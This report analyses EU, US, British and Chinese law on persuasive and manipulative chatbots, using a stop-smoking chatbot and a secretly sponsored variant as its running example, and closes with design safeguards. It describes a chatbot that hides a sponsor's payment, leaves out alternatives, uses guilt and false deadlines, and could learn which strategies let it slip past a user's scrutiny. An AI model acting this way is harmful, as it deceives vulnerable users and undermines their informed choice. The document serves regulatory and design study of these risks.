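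The result for the gum maker is less certain. Suppose its chatbot steers a smoker away from a prescription medicine that would have suited her better, and she goes on smoking for years. A smoking-related illness is a significant harm, but many people who take the medicine also fail to quit, so it would be hard to connect her illness to the chatbot. With 100,000 users, though, a trial might show that the chatbot lowered the number who quit, which would make the case against the gum maker much stronger.

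### What changed after the 2021 draft

Al Anaissy and colleagues criticised the AI Act when it was still the Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted version is different in most of the places that matter to a chatbot that argues:

| | 2021 draft | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | subliminal only | subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Intention | the system is used "in order to" distort behaviour | distortion as an aim or an effect |
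| Harm | physical or psychological | any significant harm, including financial |
| Vulnerability | age, physical or mental disability | age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Informed decision | no separate test | appreciable impairment, under point (a) |
| Influence on votes | not on the high-risk list | on the high-risk list |

Three objections to the 2021 draft were sound at the time but no longer hold: that its ban on subliminal techniques would miss nearly everything a text chatbot does, that it ignored financial loss, and that it let providers off if they had not meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The broker's chatbot would probably have escaped the draft because it used no subliminal technique and mainly cost the man money.

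Other objections still apply. The Act still doesn't define a manipulative technique, so developers depend on non-binding guidelines to explain the term. The ban still requires outcome harm as well as the process harm of manipulation, and the word "significant" has raised the threshold for outcome harm. The graph of arguments, sources and persuasion strategies that Al Anaissy and colleagues want users to see after a chat also remains voluntary.

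### Chatbots that seek votes

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Providers may offer systems for these uses only if they meet extra requirements, such as risk management, good data and human oversight. Point 8(b) covers systems "intended to be used" to sway the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, such a system must undergo a risk assessment before it enters the EU market. Tools that only organise a campaign, such as software that plans canvassers' routes, are exempt because voters are not directly exposed to their output.

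Whether a chatbot is high-risk under point 8(b) depends on its intended purpose, which is determined by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot that happens to change some votes while answering questions about tax is not high-risk for that reason alone. But if a political party instructs the same chatbot to win votes for its candidate, the party gives it a new purpose and can take on the provider's duties. A chatbot that collects signatures for a petition, like those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, falls outside point 8(b) unless it is also intended to influence an election or referendum.

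Some cases will fall in between, such as a campaign group's chatbot that criticises one party's climate policy a month before an election without mentioning the vote. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. The guidelines are meant to help with classification, but as a draft they give developers little certainty.

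These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for some systems released before the rules apply. Campaigns can therefore use vote-seeking chatbots in any election before December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, although Article 5 already applies to these chatbots.

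Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising also applies where a chatbot's messages count as political advertising. The Regulation has no special rules for chatbots, but its definition covers messages spread by any means, normally for payment or as part of a campaign, if they come from or on behalf of a political actor or are designed and likely to influence a vote or a legislative process. This definition is wider than point 8(b) of Annex III to the AI Act. If a health charity paid for a chatbot that urged smokers to support a ban on flavoured vapes, the chatbot would not be high-risk, but its messages could well be political advertising.

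Such advertising must be labelled as political and name its sponsor. The European Commission summarises the further limits on online targeting, which have applied since October 2025. A campaign may target people only with personal data that it collected from them and with their explicit consent. It may not profile them using sensitive data, such as data about their health or religion, or target anyone more than a year below voting age. It must also explain its targeting methods, including any use of AI. These rules would stop the charity from buying a list of likely smokers and sending each one a tailored argument, but they don't require the argument to be true.

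### Consumer law today

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits the sponsored variant better, because it has no threshold of significant harm. It forbids traders to mislead consumers or use aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. A practice is unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken, so the authorities do not have to show that any particular smoker bought gum because of it.

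In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed but not perfectly rational. The European Commission cites *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. This matters for chatbots because much of what makes them persuasive would not sway a perfectly rational person.

Hiding the gum maker's payment would probably be a misleading omission, since the Directive requires traders to reveal commercial intent that isn't already apparent. Leaving out the alternatives could be one too, if the smoker needs to know about them to decide whether to buy. A false claim that a discount ends tonight is on the Directive's list of practices that are always unfair. The bad version of the sponsored chatbot would therefore probably break consumer law, even though Article 5 probably doesn't prohibit it.

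But the Directive applies to commercial practices, and a public service that only argues for quitting sells nothing. If the service is paid to promote gum, it may be acting on the gum maker's behalf, and the Directive can then apply to both.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the Directive. It is not law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Despite its name, the Act would cover unfair practices online and offline, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

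The Digital Fairness Act's main addition for chatbot designers is Article 10, which would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms, not an ordinary company's website. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, which would presumably include a chat window. It is less clear whether a single misleading reply would break Article 10 or only the general rules on misleading practices.

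An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report on a leaked draft from two days before publication, describes ten such designs. Several could easily occur in a conversation about gum:

- wrongly suggesting that there are no alternatives
- making false or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity
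- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- constantly pressing people to change a choice they have already made

The leaked draft also contained specific rules for AI chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships, and for AI agents that shop for people. A company that builds either should check the published proposal, since the final wording may differ from the leaked draft. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

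Two smaller changes in the proposal could matter as much to ordinary chatbots. The first would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision that the law can protect. This would make it easier to challenge a commercial companion app that tries to keep users from leaving by hinting that it has one more thing to tell them. The second would widen the test of vulnerability beyond age, disability and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Severe nicotine withdrawal might qualify, although the word "grave" leaves room for argument.

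The proposal goes less far on personalisation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that it would ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, or aimed at people the trader is reasonably certain are minors. The gum maker, for example, could not use a profile built on a smoker's health data to choose advertisements for her. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not include one. In *Policy Brief DFA*, the DSA Observatory (2026) had asked for a still broader rule that would treat exploiting "digital vulnerability" as a failure of professional diligence.

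The Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread cross-border breaches. National law would still have to allow maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for coordinated cross-border cases. The new rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, so they will not affect a chatbot launched in the next few months, but a designer who expects to run one for several years would save money by avoiding the listed practices now.

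### Small harms to many people

A weakness of Article 5 is that small losses to many people don't seem to add up to the "significant harm" it requires. If the gum maker's chatbot misled 200,000 smokers into spending €15 each on gum they did not need, they would lose €3 million in total, but none of them would suffer significant financial harm. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but the European Commission also says that the individual effects must always be "material and significant".

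The main argument for keeping the threshold is that a lower one would cover ordinary advocacy. Charities use pity and guilt, campaigners simplify, and doctors frighten patients. If any harm were enough, a hostile regulator could threaten a campaign group with very large fines because its chatbot had made people anxious about pollution. Many groups would stop using such chatbots or make them too bland to persuade anyone.

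This argument overstates what a lower threshold would do. An honest appeal would remain legal because the ban would still cover only manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's decision. But those conditions are vague enough that a campaigner could not be sure of winning in court, and the harm threshold protects against that uncertainty. Because the fines are so high, it makes sense to keep the threshold.

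The Directive shows that a law on commercial persuasion does not need the threshold. It has applied for almost two decades without ending advertising, partly because it names specific practices, such as false deadlines, that traders can recognise and avoid. The 200,000 smokers should therefore look to consumer law for protection.

EU law has no equivalent of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive for non-commercial persuasion. A political chatbot that gave a million voters false figures about a tax plan might cause none of them significant harm, so Article 5 of the AI Act might not apply. The Directive would not apply either, because the chatbot sold them nothing. The rules on political advertising would require disclosure of who had paid for the chatbot, but not correction of the figures. A charity's chatbot that invented a child to collect €5 donations would probably fall outside both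 Article 5 and the Directive, leaving donors to rely on national laws against fraud.

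## What the law requires in the United States, Britain and China

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general ban on manipulative AI like the EU's. The closest American state law is in Texas, which since January 2026 has forbidden AI systems that intentionally encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The stop-smoking chatbot does none of these. Both countries otherwise rely mostly on consumer law, which restricts the gum maker much more than it restricts a service that only argues for quitting. China has rules for chatbots that form emotional bonds with their users.

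### American consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, forbids unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The Act probably doesn't cover a state health department doing its public duties. Many charities also fall outside it, because it covers corporations that operate for profit. It does cover the gum maker and a commercial chatbot developer.

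A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it could affect their decisions about a product. The FTC said in its 1983 policy statement on deception that it judges a practice from the viewpoint of the group the seller addresses. It would therefore judge the sponsored variant by what a smoker trying to quit would believe. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her.

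Old cases about disguised advertising fit the sponsored variant surprisingly well. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, from 2015, describes several:

- Sellers of mortgage relief made radio advertisements that sounded like announcements from the US government. A court found them deceptive, noting that the sellers wanted to borrow the government's credibility.
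- Makers of children's supplements ran a website that posed as an independent source of scientific information about a health condition.
- Encyclopedia salespeople got into people's homes by posing as researchers or delivering prizes. The FTC ordered them to show a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in.

A chatbot that carries a health service's name and secretly promotes one company's gum combines the first two. The encyclopedia case shows that a seller who makes first contact by deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying, so the gum maker could not wait until the checkout page to reveal its role. In cases about long television advertisements made to look like ordinary programmes, the FTC usually required a notice at the start and another each time viewers heard how to order. A sponsored chatbot could likewise show a notice at the start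 and again whenever it recommends the gum.

Unfairness is a separate ground, for which the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. According to the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The FTC could therefore add up the small losses of 200,000 misled gum buyers, which Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does not clearly allow. A smoker also cannot easily avoid the loss if the chatbot never mentions the treatments that would have suited her better.

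The main weakness of Section 5 is its penalties. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and a company generally faces fines only if it breaks that order, violates a specific FTC rule or knowingly repeats a practice that the FTC condemned in an earlier order. The statute caps fines at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $50,000. Users cannot sue under Section 5, though many state consumer laws let them sue.

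### Secret instructions to the model

In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying Section 5 to companies that steer their AI systems towards undisclosed aims, and presented this as a response to "ideological" distortion (FTC, 2026). But Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) explains that the proposal applies regardless of a company's motive, so it also covers steering for profit. A clear example would be an instruction to favour the sponsor's gum whatever the smoker needs.

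Companies comply by disclosing the aim. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that disclosure may not be enough if it is only a sentence in the terms of service or a single notice that later marketing contradicts. Companies that adapt another firm's model for their own customers could also be liable. False statements that result from a model's technical limits would not break the rule by themselves, but misleading users about how often they occur might.

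The proposal is a draft policy statement, not law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls policy statements the least binding tool the FTC has. Comments closed on 31 July, and no final version appears to have followed. The gum maker has little to gain from the delay, because the FTC can already use the disguised-advertising cases against it.

### State chatbot laws

Several states have gone further than Congress. These are the laws most relevant to a persuasive chatbot:

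| Law | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, bots | July 2019 | do not pass a bot off as human to deceive people into a purchase or a vote |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | May 2025 | disclose the AI, label advertisements, do not target them using what users type |
| New York, companions | November 2025 | disclose the AI at the start and every three hours, respond to signs of suicide risk |
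| California, companions | January 2026 | disclose the AI, have a crisis protocol, protect minors |
| Oregon and Washington, companions | from January 2027 | similar duties, with a right for users to sue |

A company breaks California's bot law only if it intends to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation, and does so to sell something or influence a vote. A company that clearly tells users they are talking to a bot has a complete defence. The law does not apply to a chatbot that argues only for quitting, and it does not require anyone to disclose a chatbot's goal.

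Whether the companion laws apply depends on how close the chatbot's relationship with the user is. Washington's law covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user" and excludes those used only for customer service, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). A smoker who talks to the health service's chatbot once is probably not in such a relationship. If the service adds a memory, a name and an evening message asking how she feels, these features may help her stay off cigarettes, but each brings the chatbot closer to the definition. The service should then get legal advice for each state.

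If the chatbot did count as a companion, the requirements would vary by state. California requires special protection for minors, including periodic breaks and the blocking of sexual content (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon and Washington also regulate designs that keep people engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and the farewell messages of companion apps might break those rules. Oregon lets users claim $1,000 for each violation (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

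Utah's law on mental-health chatbots could limit the sponsored variant more directly than any other American law discussed here. It applies if a supplier presents a chatbot as able to treat or help manage a mental-health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. American psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual lists tobacco use disorder, so a chatbot that promises to treat nicotine addiction might qualify, although this reading is untested. The chatbot would then have to label any advertisement and disclose the business relationship behind it. The company could not use what the smoker typed to decide whether to show her an advertisement or which product to advertise. That would forbid the gum maker's most obvious plan, which is to have the chatbot offer her the gum when she mentions cravings.

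More states are following. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve with companion laws by mid-year, although it lists only eleven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) found nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The bills' definitions will matter as much as their number, because technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted, as McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports.

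### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 opposed a patchwork of state rules, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The order told the FTC to explain when Section 5 of the FTC Act would override state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". The FTC's proposal states that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Its main example is Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

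The argument is a poor fit for most chatbot laws, because a company can tell a smoker that she is talking to an AI, or give her a crisis number, without changing a true answer into a false one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, denies that the FTC has any power to displace state laws this way. EPIC (2026) argued in its comments that complying with consumer protections is not deceptive. If the FTC persists, the courts will have to decide.

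Congress could settle the matter with a federal statute, which can override state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft concerned state laws on AI development, so it might leave in place many rules on how chatbots are used. The draft has not become law.

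### Free speech as a limit on regulation

American lawmakers could not simply copy a broad ban on persuasive techniques, because the First Amendment protects attempts to persuade, including bad ones. Courts usually strike down a law that restricts private, non-commercial speech because of its content, unless the government shows a compelling reason and uses the narrowest workable means. Even lies often have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals.

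Commercial speech has less protection. The government can ban misleading advertisements outright, which is why the FTC can act against the gum maker's false claims, but restricting truthful ones is harder. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law meant to stop drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to tailor their sales pitches. The Court wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". Limiting a chatbot merely because trials showed it to be very persuasive would conflict with that reasoning, so a state would do better to target deception.

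Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. Courts tend to uphold rules that require advertisements to include plain, uncontroversial facts, so a state could probably require the chatbot to name its sponsor. It is less clear that a state could force a private anti-smoking charity to describe its methods before every conversation, because the charity is advocating a cause rather than selling a product.

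All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, after a mother sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The company argued that the Constitution protects speech whoever or whatever produces it, and that users have a right to receive it. The mother's lawyers cited a 1980s case about a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The judge, Anne Conway, let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage.

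Settlements in chatbot suits have left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out. The answer could decide many claims for damages, most of which would fail if the output is protected. Denying protection is also dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that a government could then dictate which views on gender or marriage chatbots may express.

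The chatbot's design might affect whether the First Amendment protects its replies. If a charity's staff wrote every argument in a graph, the replies are the charity's own words, and it is hard to see why they would lose protection when sent through software. A language model's sentences have no human author in the same sense, although the charity chose the goal and wrote the instruction. A state can, however, restrict what its own health department's chatbot argues without violating the department's freedom of speech, because the First Amendment protects people from the government.

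### Britain

Britain's main rules on unfair commercial practices have been in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 since April 2025. Most of them come from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which Britain used to follow, so hiding the gum maker's payment or inventing a deadline is as risky as it is in the EU. The Act also bans false claims that a public body has endorsed a product, whatever their effect. If the chatbot invented an ex-smoker who praised the gum, the story might also break the ban on fake reviews.

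The Act already goes further than the Directive on vulnerability by recognising that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable. This could plausibly cover a smoker in her first week without cigarettes.

The rules apply when a business promotes its own product or another trader's, so they would cover both the gum maker and a developer paid to build gum recommendations into a chatbot. They probably do not cover a free public chatbot that only argues for quitting smoking. Nicotine gum is a licensed medicine in Britain, so separate advertising rules also apply.

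The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the Act and can impose fines without going to court first. Pinsent Masons puts the maximum at 10% of worldwide turnover, which is higher than the top fine for banned practices under the EU's AI Act. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if their AI agent does something illegal, even if another company supplied it, so the sponsor could not blame the language model or its developer.

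Under the guidance, businesses should also tell customers when they are using AI. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. Britain has no general equivalent of the EU's duty to disclose a chatbot, but a business that lets customers believe they are talking to a human adviser risks breaking the rules on misleading practices.

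### China

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in April. The measures are aimed at services that offer emotional interaction. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* traces them to worries about dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older adults.

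China's draft rules of December 2025 barred providers from inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". The ban was not limited to sales and, unlike the EU's rule, did not require significant harm. The final Chinese text may be worded differently, so designers would need to check it before relying on the draft.

As in America, much depends on whether the smoker has a relationship with the chatbot. A chatbot that only answers objections about weight gain probably falls outside the measures, but one that plays a caring friend who would be hurt by a relapse is much more likely to be covered.

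Even the plain version may fall under a separate set of measures on the ethical review of AI, which Chinese regulators issued in March 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, these require expert review for some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A stop-smoking chatbot is meant to change behaviour and health, so its developer should at least check whether it needs such a review. The measures are unusual among the regimes compared here because they may require someone to examine the chatbot's persuasion before anyone uses it.

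For the sponsor, China's Advertising Law is the greater obstacle. It forbids internet services to publish advertisements for medicines disguised as health advice, and a health chatbot that promotes gum without disclosing the payment closely fits that description. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

### The two versions compared

The table adds the EU for comparison. It assumes that the health service's own chatbot argues honestly, and it lists what the sponsored variant must avoid.

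| Place | Health service's own chatbot | What the sponsored variant must not do | What users must learn | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | allowed | hide the payment or mislead smokers about the alternatives | that it is an AI, and who pays | national authorities |
| US, federal | probably outside Section 5 | pass off paid promotion as impartial health advice | who pays, prominently and before the sales pitch | FTC |
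| US, states | outside most chatbot laws unless it acts as a companion or therapist | pose as human to sell gum (California), or target advertisements using what she types (Utah, if its law applies) | that it is an AI, where a state's law applies; in Utah also who pays | state attorneys general and consumer agencies, and users in some states |
| Britain | probably outside the 2024 Act | hide the payment, invent deadlines or claim a false endorsement | who pays; the CMA also expects an AI notice | CMA and local trading standards officers |
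| China | probably outside the July measures unless it offers an emotional relationship; may need ethical review | disguise medicine advertising as health advice | that the content is AI-generated, and that an advertisement is one | Cyberspace Administration and market regulator |

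## Building the limits into the dialogue

A health service that knows these laws still has to decide how its chatbot should respond when a smoker types "I'd only get fat" or "leave me alone". The service can build some of the limits into the arguments and others into the software that controls the conversation.

### Labels, a graph and ratings

Al Anaissy and colleagues propose a method for showing users how a chatbot tried to persuade them and letting them object. It has four steps:

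1. Label each of the chatbot's arguments with its persuasion strategy, if it has one, and with the source of its information, such as a scientific paper, a government website or an online forum.
2. Let the user and the chatbot talk as usual.
3. When the conversation ends, show the user a graph of every argument from both sides, with the attacks between them, the labels, and who made each argument.
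4. Let the user rate each of the chatbot's arguments from 0 to 1 for how ethical it seems, going by intuition.

Designers can then remove arguments, or whole strategies, that get very low ratings. Al Anaissy and colleagues also suggest a system that uses a new user's personal details or personality to predict which strategies and sources she will find acceptable. They call a chatbot that does this "ethically adaptive".

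In the conversation that illustrates the graph, a chatbot recommends meditation to the busy head of a start-up. One argument cites health experts, links to a US government website and has a rating of 0.9. Another says that many athletes and chief executives swear by meditation, gives no source and has a rating of 0.6. The labels help here because the user can see at a glance which claim has a source.

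The labels and ratings can also leave out a lot, as the same conversation shows. When the user worries that meditation might make him anxious or restless, the chatbot replies that such experiences are often a sign of progress. This reply explains away a possible side effect without citing a source, yet it is also rated 0.6. The label "source specified" is applied to a wellness website as well as the government one, so users can't tell from it whether a source is any good. Al Anaissy and colleagues did not test the method on real users.

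### A worked example

The proposal doesn't specify how to combine different users' ratings or how low a rating must be for removal. This invented example uses a simple average and a threshold of 0.5.

The example starts from the earlier dispute about weight gain: quitting would be good for the smoker's health (A1), she would put on weight (A2), exercise can limit the gain (A3), and her bad knee rules out exercise (A4). The chatbot has two stored arguments left. A5 attacks her point about the knee, and A6 attacks her worry about weight. Five earlier users have rated the chatbot's replies:

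| Reply | Strategy | Source | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3: exercise can limit the weight gain | logical appeal | clinical guidance | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.84 |
| A5: swimming would spare your knee | logical appeal | physiotherapist | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.74 |
| A6: think what losing you over a few kilos would do to your daughter | emotion appeal (guilt) | none | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.28 |

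Suppose the chatbot prefers to attack objections to its goal directly. Without a filter, it sends A6. A6 defeats A2 and nothing attacks A6, so the grounded extension of the arguments used so far is {A1, A4, A6}. The goal is accepted even though the chatbot has ignored her knee.

With the filter, the service deletes A6 and its attack on A2. The chatbot then replies with A5, which reinstates A3 as before. The grounded extension is now {A1, A3, A5}, so the goal is accepted again, this time because of practical advice.

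Now suppose she answers that she can't swim (A7). This defeats A5, and the chatbot has no reply left. The grounded extension shrinks to {A4, A7}, which leaves the conflict between quitting and weight gain undecided. If the service had kept A6, the chatbot could have used guilt to defend its goal. Deleting A6 shows where the designers should add an approved reply, for example that quitting is much better for her health even if she gains weight.

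Five ratings are too few for a firm decision. The 95% interval around A6's average runs from about 0.04 to 0.52, which just includes the threshold. With 50 ratings and the same spread, the interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.33. The threshold is also a judgement, and A6 would survive if it were 0.25.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If nine users give an argument about calories 0.9 and a tenth, who has had an eating disorder, gives it 0, the average is still 0.81. Someone at the service should therefore look at the lowest ratings as well as the averages.

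### Problems with timing and taste

The graph appears only after the chatbot has finished persuading. If A6 led the smoker to book a call, she learns that it was a guilt appeal only after booking. A card shown before the chat can disclose the aim, but it can't label arguments that the chatbot hasn't made yet.

ArgChat, an online tool for debating a topic with a chatbot, shows the graph in a panel beside the conversation. This solves the timing problem, but the user has to choose an argument already in the conversation and specify whether her own attacks or supports it. Few people with a nicotine craving would bother to do this. The stop-smoking chatbot could instead print a short label under each reply, such as "Reason, from clinical guidance", and offer the full graph before the user confirms a booking.

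Ratings also reflect how much users like a statement. A smoker might give 0.2 to a true statement about lung cancer because it upset her, and 0.9 to a comforting falsehood. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, most people who discussed purchases with a secretly biased assistant described it as helpful, so they might well have rated its arguments highly. Only people who stay to see the graph give ratings, so the ratings leave out those who quit in annoyance, perhaps because of a guilt appeal.

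The service should treat a low average user rating as a reason to review or remove an argument, but never treat a high one as proof that the argument is fair or true. It should not let ratings remove safety warnings. Otherwise, users who find a warning about nicotine gum tedious could get it removed by rating it poorly, and the gum maker would have a reason to encourage them.

### When ratings become a guide to persuasion

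The "ethically adaptive" version carries a larger risk because the strategies that a user finds acceptable are also the ones she is least likely to question. A system meant to be persuasive as well as ethical could use a record of those strategies both to respect her limits and to avoid her scrutiny.

Suppose a smoker rates how ethical she finds different types of argument, and gives personal stories 0.9 and guilt appeals 0.1. A chatbot that followed her ratings would stop using guilt. One that also tried to maximise bookings would learn to lead with stories for her and for anyone with a similar personality. It could do this without using any argument she had called unethical.

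The service can avoid most of this risk by using ratings only to remove arguments for everyone, and never to rank them for one person. It should store the ratings separately from names, transcripts and bookings, and keep them out of any training meant to make the chatbot more persuasive. It could then no longer predict that a particular smoker dislikes stories, but she can tell the chatbot, and it can stop using them.

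### Labels for generated text

A language model rarely writes the same sentence twice, so no single sentence collects enough ratings to average. Rating whole strategies is too crude, because a low score for "emotion appeal" would remove sympathy along with guilt. The service could number its approved arguments, have the model choose one and put it into its own words, and average the ratings for each argument. But rewording can still change the strategy, for example by turning "Exercise can limit the weight gain" into "doesn't your daughter deserve a mother who at least tries to exercise?"

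To build a graph from free text, software has to find the arguments and work out how they relate, a task known as argument mining. In the process Castagna and colleagues describe, the software first divides up the text and decides which parts are arguments, then identifies premises and conclusions and predicts the links between arguments. Mistakes accumulate across these steps. If three steps were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A mistaken arrow in the graph could lead the smoker to believe that the chatbot had answered her objection when it had ignored it.

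Another approach is to have the model choose a strategy before it writes. Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, instructed GPT-4o to interpret the conversation, infer a suitable strategy from a list, and then write its reply. The stop-smoking service could use the same sequence to block a forbidden strategy before the smoker sees anything. However, the model may not follow the strategy it chose, and could select "logical appeal" but still write a guilt trip.

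A second program therefore has to read the finished reply, and it will make mistakes too. In *EthiX*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil called the related task of classifying patterns of reasoning "largely understudied". They labelled arguments on 22 ethical topics by hand to help researchers train and test such classifiers.

Even a fairly good classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies contain a guilt appeal, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 180 guilt appeals, miss 20 and wrongly flag 490 other replies. If the software has the model rewrite each flagged reply, the false alarms cause a short delay. If a clinician has to read all 670, the check may be too expensive to keep. Smokers would also see the 20 missed appeals with a reassuring label, which could be worse than no label.

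### Conditions for sending a reply

The software can also hold back a reply until certain conditions are met. An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with a set of critical questions that test it. Castagna and colleagues give one for recommending a treatment: given a fact about the patient and a goal, this treatment promotes the goal, so the patient should consider it. It has four critical questions:

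- Has the patient tried the treatment before without success?
- Has it caused the patient side effects?
- Does anything about the patient make it unsuitable?
- Are there other ways to achieve the same goal?

In the graph, each question acts as a possible attack on the recommendation. The stop-smoking chatbot could hold back any recommendation of gum until it had dealt with all four questions. The last question matters most in the sponsored variant, because it makes the chatbot discuss patches and prescription medicines. However, a smoker must answer several questions about her health before she gets a suggestion. Some smokers will give up, and the service needs a lawful basis for using the answers.

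Legal duties can work the same way. The argument "The user has not seen who pays for this chatbot" could attack every reply that mentions gum until the software displays the notice. AI4Europe's *[TMP-041] Ethical chatbots* describes a small, similar European project that combines argument mining with reasoning over arguments to keep conversations ethical.

Work on the legal side is at an early stage. The European University Institute's *LCIC Workshop*, held in Chicago in June 2025, invited papers on "computable methods" of ensuring ethical persuasion, including formal logic, machine learning and language models. The call for papers listed distinguishing legitimate persuasion from manipulation as a significant challenge.

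Software can reliably check whether a notice has appeared or whether a user has said she is under 18. The EU's ban on manipulation, however, depends on whether a reply would appreciably impair an average smoker's decision and cause significant harm. Software can't determine that from a transcript, because it depends on how people react and what happens to them later. A chatbot that passes every automated check could therefore still be illegal.

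### A fixed list of strategies

The service could restrict the model to approved strategies, such as giving reasons, reporting checked stories and helping with plans. Nozue and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much less persuasive this might make the model. Their chatbots asked for charitable donations in 300 conversations with users simulated by another copy of GPT-4o. A conversation counted as a success if the simulated user clearly intended to donate.

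| Strategies the chatbot could choose from | All simulated users | Those who began as firm refusers |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.3% | 8.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' ten | 76.0% | 33.9% |
| 31, including scarcity and time pressure | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The ten-strategy list did much better than no list, so limiting a model to a list need not weaken it. Cutting the list from 31 strategies to ten lowered the success rate by 7.3 percentage points overall and by 16.1 points among the firm refusers. Much of the longer list's advantage therefore came from persuading people who had started out unwilling, and a fair chatbot should be most careful about pressing them.

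Simulated users may give in more easily than real ones, or for different reasons. The experiment doesn't show which of the extra strategies helped. The longer list included harmless techniques as well as time pressure, so banning only the suspect ones could weaken persuasion less than banning all the extras. A list of fair strategies is a sensible restriction, but the software still has to check that the model follows it.

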